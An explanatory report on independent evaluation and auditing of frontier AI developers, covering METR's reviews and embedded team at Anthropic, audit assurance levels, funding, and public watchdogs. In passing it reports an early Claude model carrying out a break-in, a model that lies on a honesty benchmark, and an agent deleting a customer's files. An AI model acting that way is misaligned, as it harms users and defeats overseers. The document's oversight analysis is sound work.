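METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic will weaken as models improve. A model that cannot do much harm is safe even if its goals are bad and it is poorly monitored, but a more capable successor might not be. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as it trains larger models. If that happened, Anthropic would have to rely on its alignment work and safeguards, the parts of its case that METR found less convincing.

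### Accepting the conclusion, rejecting the argument

METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

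Sample size matters because a few people can easily all agree by chance. If 20 randomly chosen employees all answered "no" to a survey question, as many as 14% of all staff could plausibly still think "yes". If one of the 20 had left the question blank, counting the blank as a "no" would make the evidence look slightly stronger than it was.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which dealt mainly with full automation of AI research. A model might be dangerous if it could greatly speed up that research, even if it couldn't do all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

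Anthropic had therefore reached the right conclusion about the model without showing that it was right. A company that uses the same weak survey on a more dangerous model could get the same reassuring answer. Some of METR's evidence also did not exist when Anthropic released the model. METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report after the review, so the criticism seems to have had some effect, but it could not have influenced the launch.

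### Inside Anthropic

Amodei promised in September to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team, from METR, on 15 October. Anthropic wants the evaluators to draw public conclusions from material that it cannot publish. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that the company could no longer block METR's conclusions. The five tests show how much changed:

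| Test | METR's October review | METR's embedded team |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose it? | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays it? | METR has its own donors | METR has its own donors; Anthropic supplies workspace and equipment |
| What may it see? | The internal risk report | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors |
| What may it publish? | Anything Anthropic did not veto or redact | Its findings, except for agreed kinds of sensitive information; Anthropic decides what falls within them |
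| What can it stop? | Nothing | Nothing |

Preparing for an outside inspection can itself uncover problems. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic came across a set that its July search for break-ins had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these records showed a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found this one itself, but it might not have looked again if it hadn't been sharing records with METR.

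Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. Its first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. If METR's six employees divided the flagged records between them and spent a minute on each, they would need nearly 13 years of full working days. An embedded team must therefore work from samples or use AI to read the records. If it uses the developer's own model, it has to check that the model reliably assesses records of its own behaviour and that of related models. Tools from outside the company, such as Transluce's, could reduce this problem.

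On 5 November, METR published two reports based on much deeper access. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic sets that threshold itself and had changed it since its previous risk report. METR's disagreement is valuable because the threshold is supposed to give warning while the risk is still low.

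METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers. That is a reasonable safety concern, though the redactions also suit Anthropic commercially. METR could state its main conclusions freely and tell readers when those conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether they would have interpreted it differently. Deeper access gave METR a better basis for its judgement, but the public had to rely more on METR's honesty and skill.

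SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

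Such ties could make an evaluator more lenient without anyone noticing, and METR's disclosure does not remove them. But METR has been critical in its reviews of Anthropic, rejecting the company's arguments, reporting weak monitoring and questioning whether a threshold had already been crossed. It has previously said that it did not mean to present itself as an auditor or as a source of meaningful accountability. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but SE Gyges is right that METR cannot check Anthropic the way a regulator checks a bank. METR can still supply evidence to people with more power, such as Anthropic's directors.

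### The evaluators' own conditions

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in independent evaluations. Without such a standard, a company can use the term "independent testing" for both a week with the public model and a month with its internal records.

In September 2026 the forum followed AEF-1 with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which calls on every frontier developer to embed independent evaluators. More than 200 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations signed it. Anthropic had made its promise before the letter came out, and it gave METR access within a month of publication. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with external auditors or evaluators. That promise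 is looser, because a company could keep it by hiring an evaluator for a short test.

OpenAI had also promised to let outside monitors in, and in October three of its former researchers publicly urged it to keep its word. Google and Meta gave METR access for the one-month spring pilot, but a permanent team requires much more of a company.

Companies and evaluators may want different things from outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers, says these assessments can, "where appropriate", confirm a developer's safety claims, add an independent method and supply missing expertise. In their letter, the evaluators ask for a lasting presence in every company, whether or not the company considers it appropriate.

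Access is also of limited use to an evaluator without the right skills, as Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference in October, according to EconoTimes. She said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights. Evaluators also need to test the software around a model, because good software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

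### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company relies on the company's employees to explain which records matter and what went wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and at least one of them attributes his dismissal to his contact with METR.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were "about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly say what information was involved.

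Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

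Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can give an evaluator needed information and still break a rule about how to share it. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and its critics cannot tell from the public evidence whether it applied its rules fairly. But the effect on other employees does not depend on who is right. The researchers feared that what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An engineer who has heard only that colleagues lost their jobs after talking to evaluators may answer evaluators' questions as briefly as possible.

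OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing its rules for staff who speak to evaluators, including what they may share without asking a manager. Anthropic's arrangement with METR suggests a better approach, which is to let evaluators see sensitive material and remove secrets before publication. Staff could then speak more freely, because a careless remark to an evaluator would not make a secret public. Evaluators would need good security for this to work. METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

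### When a developer withdraws access

Anthropic's promise to embed evaluators was unilateral, and SE Gyges objects that Anthropic could also withdraw their access. That objection is hard to answer. METR could embarrass Anthropic by announcing that it had lost access, but it would know nothing about what happened afterwards. An evaluator might also soften its criticism to keep its access. METR's reviews so far do not suggest that it has done this, but it has not yet had to tell Anthropic that an important model is too dangerous to release.

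A multi-year agreement like the one Nguyen and colleagues propose would make it harder for a developer to withdraw access, especially if the developer had to give public reasons for ending the agreement early and let the evaluators finish any investigation already under way. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If governments guaranteed access, an evaluator could publish an unwelcome finding without risking removal.

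## How should an outside audit be done, and who should pay for it?

METR decides what to examine at Anthropic, and its readers have no common scale for judging how thorough its review was. Brundage and colleagues proposed such a scale in January 2026. They propose audits that would cover a whole company at one of four levels of assurance, the highest of which nobody can yet provide, but they leave open who should pay. The best evidence on that question comes from pollution auditors in India, who reported far more honestly when other inspectors rechecked their work and the factories no longer chose or paid them.

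### What an auditor would examine

The proposed audit covers four kinds of risk: people misusing a model, a model behaving in ways nobody intended, theft or tampering, and harms from ordinary use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. For each risk, the auditor would check whether the company's claims are true. The auditor would also judge the company's practices against the company's own policies, the law and industry best practice, because a company could otherwise pass by being truthful about poor practices.

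An accurate test of one model can still give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". An auditor might test the public model while staff use a riskier research version. The company might relax a filter or give the model a new tool after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still do harm as part of an agent that carries out a long series of steps. Or the company might protect its public service well but its model weights badly, and a thief could then run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

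Auditors would look at the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. If a developer cannot account for a large share of its computing, it may have trained a model it has not mentioned. Auditors also need to know who wrote each internal document, and under what pressure, to judge how far to trust it.

### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain, and their dates for the two highest levels assumed that serious investment would begin soon.

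| Level | Length | What the auditor mainly relies on | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, and the company's own statements | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Evidence that the auditor gathers itself, from samples | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Continuous access to any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
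| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Checks that should work even if the company tries to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at AAL-1. METR's embedded team at Anthropic now has some of the access a higher level would require.

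### Following one claim through the levels

Suppose Corvane, the invented developer, says its model weights are protected against theft. The evidence that Brundage and colleagues list for each level suggests how an audit of this claim would go, although they do not work through this example.

At AAL-1, Corvane gives the auditor a written statement about its security and an organisation chart, and lets it interview a few key staff. The auditor might notice an obvious contradiction, such as a policy that requires approval for every copy of the weights when nobody is responsible for approving copies. Testing the model through its normal interface would reveal almost nothing about theft. The auditor could conclude only that it had seen nothing to contradict Corvane's claim.

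At AAL-2, the auditor has months to read reports of past incidents, question staff in several departments and inspect samples of the records. It might also hire specialists to try to break in. It could check 50 occasions on which someone copied the weights to see whether each was approved. Even if all 50 were, up to 6% of all copies could still plausibly lack approval, and a single copy is enough for a theft. The sample would also miss any copy that Corvane did not record. An audit at this level is good at finding carelessness but could miss a well-hidden theft.

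At AAL-3, the auditor could examine any system it chose and would directly check every important security control. It would stay for years, with automatic monitoring to alert it when something changed. Corvane would find it hard to hide a forgotten backup or an unauthorised account. The auditor would still be assuming the monitoring worked, however, so an intruder who had taken control of it might escape notice. Someone other than Corvane would have to pay for the audit.

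AAL-4 is designed for cases where Corvane might be lying. Several independently selected teams would make unannounced inspections, use records that nobody can secretly alter, and take sample hardware apart to look for tampering. Whistleblowers could earn a bounty for reporting a theft. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as a safety agreement between the United States and China, in which neither side would take the other's word. They also point out that somebody could carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Even the strictest auditor could show only that this would have been very hard to do without leaving a trace, not that it had never happened.

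### How internal audit differs

Companies can also audit themselves. Internal auditors check how a company manages its risks and report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. Listed companies and banks routinely have them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) set out the options for AI developers in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They found little evidence that the existing checks on these companies, mostly model tests and security certificates, covered governance of the whole organisation.

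Auditors could examine the models, the systems around them or the company's governance. Tests of models give the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities, but they are expensive and soon go out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards. Reviews of governance are cheaper and stay valid for longer. Audits of the surrounding systems should cover the security of model weights, since training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop someone from stealing it.

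| Test | Internal audit | The outside audit that Brundage and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it? | The company | The company at lower levels; independently selected teams at the highest |
| Who pays it? | The company | Undecided, but not the company from AAL-3 upwards |
| What may it see? | In principle, everything | More at each level |
| What may it publish? | Usually nothing; it reports to the board | A public summary of its scope, level and conclusions |
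| What can it stop? | Nothing, but the board can act on its findings | Nothing, unless a law, insurer or customer requires a good result |

An internal auditor could monitor Corvane's weights all year without giving outsiders sensitive access. The company could also combine internal and external auditing, with a permanent chief auditor who brings in outside specialists and controls how much each sees. Gomez and colleagues say this can protect secrets and add credibility, but they acknowledge that auditors on the company's staff raise more doubts about independence than a fully outsourced team.

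Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to reassure the public, but it would be more useful to directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, can halt a release but appears to have no staff of its own. An auditor who reported directly to the committee might have told it about the alarm that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

### The Gujarat experiment

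In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring its more polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Despite these rules, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but a plant could reportedly buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200.

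Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Each plant under the new rules had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the result. Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks of the audit. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

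Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. A news account, *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), reports that 59% of plants were breaking the law on particulates, but standard audits caught only 7%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

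The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the readings vary. Part of this result comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and the fall shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the highest readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine.

Almost all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports gave plants reason to fear penalties mainly when their readings were far above the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was just over the limit, but in more than 70% when a reading exceeded ten times the limit.

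Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, though they had not randomised that part. They tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They warn that the effect might weaken over time, for example if the people rechecking the readings began to collude with the auditors. 3ie, an organisation that supported the study, says the regulator approved reforms in 2012 and cited the findings in its revised scheme of January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the new guidelines require random assignment.

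### What carries over to AI

The central pool is the easiest part to copy, because it works the same way with two auditors as with forty. Random assignment is harder because there are fewer auditors to choose from. The Gujarat study had 42 audit firms in its first year, while Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had between 15 and 20. For a specialised subject such as biological weapons, there might be only two or three qualified teams, and some of their members might have worked for the developer. Still, choosing at random among even three teams would prevent the developer from picking the most lenient one.

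Auditors also need time to learn how a frontier developer works. For complicated businesses, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. A fixed term of perhaps three years would let an AI auditor criticise a developer without worrying about next year's contract, though the auditor and developer might also become friendly. In a small market, each auditor has more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues doubt that this is enough to make audits reliable, because American audit and credit-rating firms have given unreliable reports even where a few firms dominated.

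Rechecking an audit works best when there is a right answer, as when an engineer returns to the same chimney to measure the smoke. No instrument can measure whether a developer's safety argument is convincing, but other parts of an AI audit are easier to repeat. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving a different auditor the same access to see whether it reaches the same conclusion. If there were only five developers, each audited once a year, rechecking 20% of audits would mean rechecking one a year, so it would be better to recheck part of every audit. Paying auditors for accuracy would be riskier, because they might learn to agree with whoever checked them on questions where competent people differ.

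The penalties are the hardest part to apply to AI. In Gujarat, plant owners knew that the regulator could close the dirtiest plants. An AI developer with a bad audit might lose customers or pay more for insurance, but even an accurate audit may change very little unless the law gives somebody the power to act on the result.

### Who could pay

If developers pay their auditors directly, the money comes from the companies that create the risk, and funding can grow with the industry. But the auditor will want to be hired again. Accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. An AI auditor with five equal clients and no other business would get 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work, but in either case the developer could still hire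 someone else.

Under a levy, every developer would pay into a pool, and an independent body would choose and pay the auditors. If five developers each needed an audit costing $5 million a year, the pool would need $25 million a year. A developer could not then punish its auditor by withholding the fee. If an industry association ran the pool, it might still keep the pool small or favour undemanding auditors. The Gujarat experiment showed that auditors behave better when a pool pays them, but the researchers raised the money themselves, so it did not show that an industry will willingly fund one.

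Philanthropists can start funding audits immediately, and auditors then don't have to take developers' money. METR's funding commitments of about $71 million show that philanthropy can provide substantial sums. But donors choose what to support and can lose interest, and charity would be paying for a safety cost that profitable companies created.

Governments can provide steadier money and already do so for their own testers. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, far more than METR or Apollo. A government could also fund private auditors, who could then pay salaries that a public agency often cannot match. But it would need rules to stop ministers from influencing the findings, and a later government could cut the budget.

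Insurers could also pay for audits, since they would lose money if an auditor rated a dangerous company too favourably. That incentive is useful for ordinary failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, but weaker for a catastrophe, which an insurer may be unable to price or may refuse to cover.

Brundage and colleagues recommended no single funding model but wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. A compulsory levy under independent control looks the most promising, based on the evidence from Gujarat. Philanthropists could pay for audits until such a levy exists.

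### What AVERI and the evaluators disclose

Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had resigned from Axon's ethics board, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes its purpose as ending self-evaluation by AI companies. AVERI is mainly a think tank. It develops standards and tools for audits and runs pilots, such as its test of Google's Gemini, but does not intend to become a large audit firm.

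AVERI has raised $7.5 million, according to The Decoder. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* names most of its donors, who include foundations, individuals and the AI Underwriting Company, and says none of them provides a majority of the money. Several current and former employees of frontier developers have also donated, but no current executives have. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), a summary of an interview, reports that AVERI takes no cash from the developers but accepts credits for using their models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered credits.

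This is a fairly good policy for an organisation that mostly does research. The credits are worth less to AVERI than a fee would be, though a developer could still stop providing them. Gifts from employees are harder to judge. The Decoder quotes Brundage as saying that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and reports that they want more accountability, but some may also own shares in the companies. The AI Underwriting Company has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account, so it could benefit if audits became common. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, including two of the company's staff and employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which might carry out the audits.

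Evaluators are generally funded by a mix of donations and payments from developers. METR relies on donors and has disclosed its staff's social ties to AI companies. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer, and forbids payment that depends on the result. METR, Transluce, SecureBio and AVERI were among the forum's founding members, but Apollo was not. Brundage, whose staff helped write the standard, calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a stricter one.

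Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules for full audits. The lead auditor could own no shares in the company, and the rest of the team would have to disclose any they held. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting the new job. Audit firms would also have to keep audits separate from consulting.

These rules would exclude many of the people who best understand frontier models, since former employees often hold private-company shares that they cannot quickly sell. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical jobs under an independent lead. A firm could abuse this by appointing a respectable lead auditor who did none of the real work. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings would help, because it would put their reputation at risk.

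### Cost, secrecy and false reassurance

Even the more expensive audits would be a small expense for the largest developers. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, more than 20,000 times the price of a $5 million audit. Staff time and delayed releases might matter more than the fee. A small company, however, might abandon a product because it could not afford an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend matching the level of assurance to the risk. They also warn against expanding audit requirements faster than the supply of auditors can grow, since that would reward audit firms for poor work.

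A developer might sue an auditor over a critical finding that hurt its share price, and the auditor would probably have far less money to defend itself. Auditors might therefore avoid the riskiest companies, which most need an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow proper practice, carefully limited so that victims can still hold someone responsible.

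Developers' objection about secrecy is stronger. An auditor with access to weights or training methods is another target for thieves, and one that works for several developers could carry secrets between them. METR's two security incidents in 2026 show that this worry is reasonable. Auditors could work on the developer's premises and computers, as companies do when they inspect each other's books before a merger. They could also divide the most sensitive material among several teams to limit the damage from a leak. But each team would then see less of the company, making it harder to avoid the abstraction errors that a company-wide audit is supposed to prevent.

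Developers can also use secrecy as an excuse to refuse access. If a developer does so without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may do, and an independent arbitrator to settle disputes. Otherwise a company could protect its reputation by hiding the worst evidence.

The most serious danger is that people will trust an audit too much. The public often thinks a financial audit guarantees that there was no fraud, although auditors promise much less. An AI developer could likewise advertise an AAL-1 audit to customers who do not know that it relies largely on what the company told the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its level, what it left out and the conditions under which it remains valid. A certificate would lapse when the company made an important change to the system. They also want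 a body to inspect the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Gujarat's auditors already risked losing their certificates, however, so such a body would have to recheck auditors' work and actually withdraw accreditation when it found bad audits.

An audit also depends on the standard the auditor applies. Brundage and colleagues note that developers' own frameworks often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about safeguards. An honest auditor could therefore confirm that a company had kept all its promises, even if they were too weak to protect anyone. Comparing the company with the industry's best practice would help, but nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria for frontier AI, so the first auditors will have to work out much of the standard as they go.

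## What can watchdogs achieve without inside access?

Campaign groups, academics and journalists don't need a developer's permission to test its public products, compare its conduct with its promises, or ask an official with legal powers to step in. By the five tests, these watchdogs are self-appointed, live mostly on donations and grants, see only what is public or leaked, publish what they like and have no power to stop a developer. They have still pushed companies into fixing biased products and helped keep OpenAI under its nonprofit's control. They have had less success holding developers to their safety commitments.

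### Testing what anyone can buy

The best-known public test of a commercial AI product is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of three systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems were sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. Their overall accuracy was 87.9% for IBM, 90% for Face++ and 93.7% for Microsoft, according to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*. When *Gender Shades* divided the faces by gender and skin colour, it found error rates of at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and, according to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* page, between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

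The researchers named the companies when they published these results. Within seven months, all three companies had released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019) retested them in August 2018 on the same set of faces and also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error in the follow-up |
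|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

Amazon and Kairos did about as badly in the follow-up as the named companies had done in the first audit. This suggests that the named companies improved because of the exposure, and not just because the whole industry was improving. The comparison is imperfect because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos earlier, and the named companies knew what kind of test they had failed. Amazon disputed its result, saying the researchers had used an outdated version of its software and that guessing gender is a different task from identifying a person.

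The problem went well beyond these five companies. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported on 189 face recognition algorithms and found that many made more false matches for some ethnic groups than for others. IBM later promised to stop developing face recognition, and Microsoft and Amazon paused deployment, according to a caption on the blog Science Borealis. Those decisions came in 2020, during protests over police violence, so the audits were probably only one cause.

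*Gender Shades* worked because anyone could use the systems, each photograph had a right answer, and the companies could fix the fault without giving up a product. Outsiders can similarly test a public chatbot by asking it for dangerous instructions or comparing its answers to different groups of people. They cannot test a model that only the developer's staff use, and fixing the problems they find might require a developer to delay a profitable launch. Published tests can also be flawed. In describing its 2022 paper on auditing, the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, said that algorithmic audits had become popular but "remain poorly defined".

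### Checking promises against conduct

Anyone can read a developer's safety framework and compare it with what the company does. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, records changes to these documents and apparent breaches of them on a website called Watchtower. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, sets out four of its cases:

| Developer | Commitment | What happened | Developer's answer |
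|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Add safeguards against misalignment when a model reaches the High level for hacking | It released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at that level, and conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards were meant only for models that can also act alone for long periods |
| Google | Run new evaluations when an update makes a model materially better | It upgraded its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, and relied on Gemini 3 Pro's evaluations | It had also run additional evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch |
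| xAI | Do not deploy a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK | A week after publishing this limit, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% | The limit did not apply to a model designed for coding |
| Anthropic | Pause development if it cannot meet its own safety thresholds | It dropped the promise in February 2026 | A company cannot make such promises alone while competitors keep going |

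The case against xAI is the clearest because the company had published a number. The case against OpenAI depends on how one reads its Preparedness Framework. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous, but no independent body could settle the argument before the launch. The case against Google depends on which model Deep Think was running, which outsiders could not see. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been using the new model all along.

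Gallagher does not report that any of the companies withdrew a model. But The Midas Project got Google to say more than it had at first, and gave reporters and officials a record they could check. xAI's later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49% on MASK, just inside the limit. xAI may have improved the model because of the limit, or it may only have worked on the score.

Anthropic broke no rule because it changed the rule first. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Transformer for *The end of voluntary pauses* that Anthropic had hoped its promise would lead to a treaty or legislation, which "hasn't materialized as of yet". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for the change. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a dangerous ability would have forced the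 company to slow down. He did not think Anthropic had given in to this pressure.

Karnofsky's point is also a problem for watchdogs, because a company that makes precise promises can be caught breaking them and is much more exposed to criticism than one that makes vague promises. The Midas Project has tried to give credit as well as blame, although news of broken promises spreads further than news of kept ones. When it rated companies in February 2025 on the commitments they had made at a summit in Seoul, it praised OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for addressing serious risks such as biological weapons, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

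### Changes that nobody announced

Watchdogs also have to notice when a framework changes. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every retrievable version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, who has to act, or how firmly the company is bound. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

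Usually they would not. Of the 392 material changes in the eight revisions that came with an account, 64% failed this test. For about half of those, the company had mentioned the general kind of commitment involved. The rest, 30% of all the changes, did not appear in the company's account at all. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

Google DeepMind once set a threshold for models that could speed up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x" compared with 2020–2024. It removed the figure and the dates in a revision that it said had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to continue enabling external research and government access. The next version left this to the company's discretion, and its twelve-item list of changes omitted this one. Companies also replaced nine files without changing the version number, though only two of the replacements were material.

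Zhu found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The share falls to about 48% when the 173 new commitments are included, so the frameworks have been growing longer while many of their older commitments have been getting weaker. By the stricter measure, companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

Zhu does not accuse the companies of hiding anything, since people who write a list of changes may simply be most interested in what they added. One weakness of the study is that only Zhu and several Claude models did the coding. The frameworks they coded included that of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the models' codes often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. The quotations are easier to trust because Zhu published the documents, so anyone can check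 them.

Zhu wants the law to require developers to list each material change to their safety policy and say whether it strengthens or weakens the policy. This would take little effort. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit for most revisions of its main safety policy, though it did not do so for its largest revision, which dropped the promise to pause.

### Grading the companies

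Ratings summarise many such findings for busy readers. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The latest edition came out in July. The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. A panel of seven then gives each company a letter grade in each area. Six are academics, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and the seventh is Sneha Revanur, president of the youth-led campaign group Encode.

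The panellists grade against fixed standards, not on a curve, but each decides how much weight to give the indicators within an area. Some panellists don't grade every area. The institute averages the panellists' grades for each area and then averages the six area grades.

| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) | Previous grade | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
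| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | D- | F |
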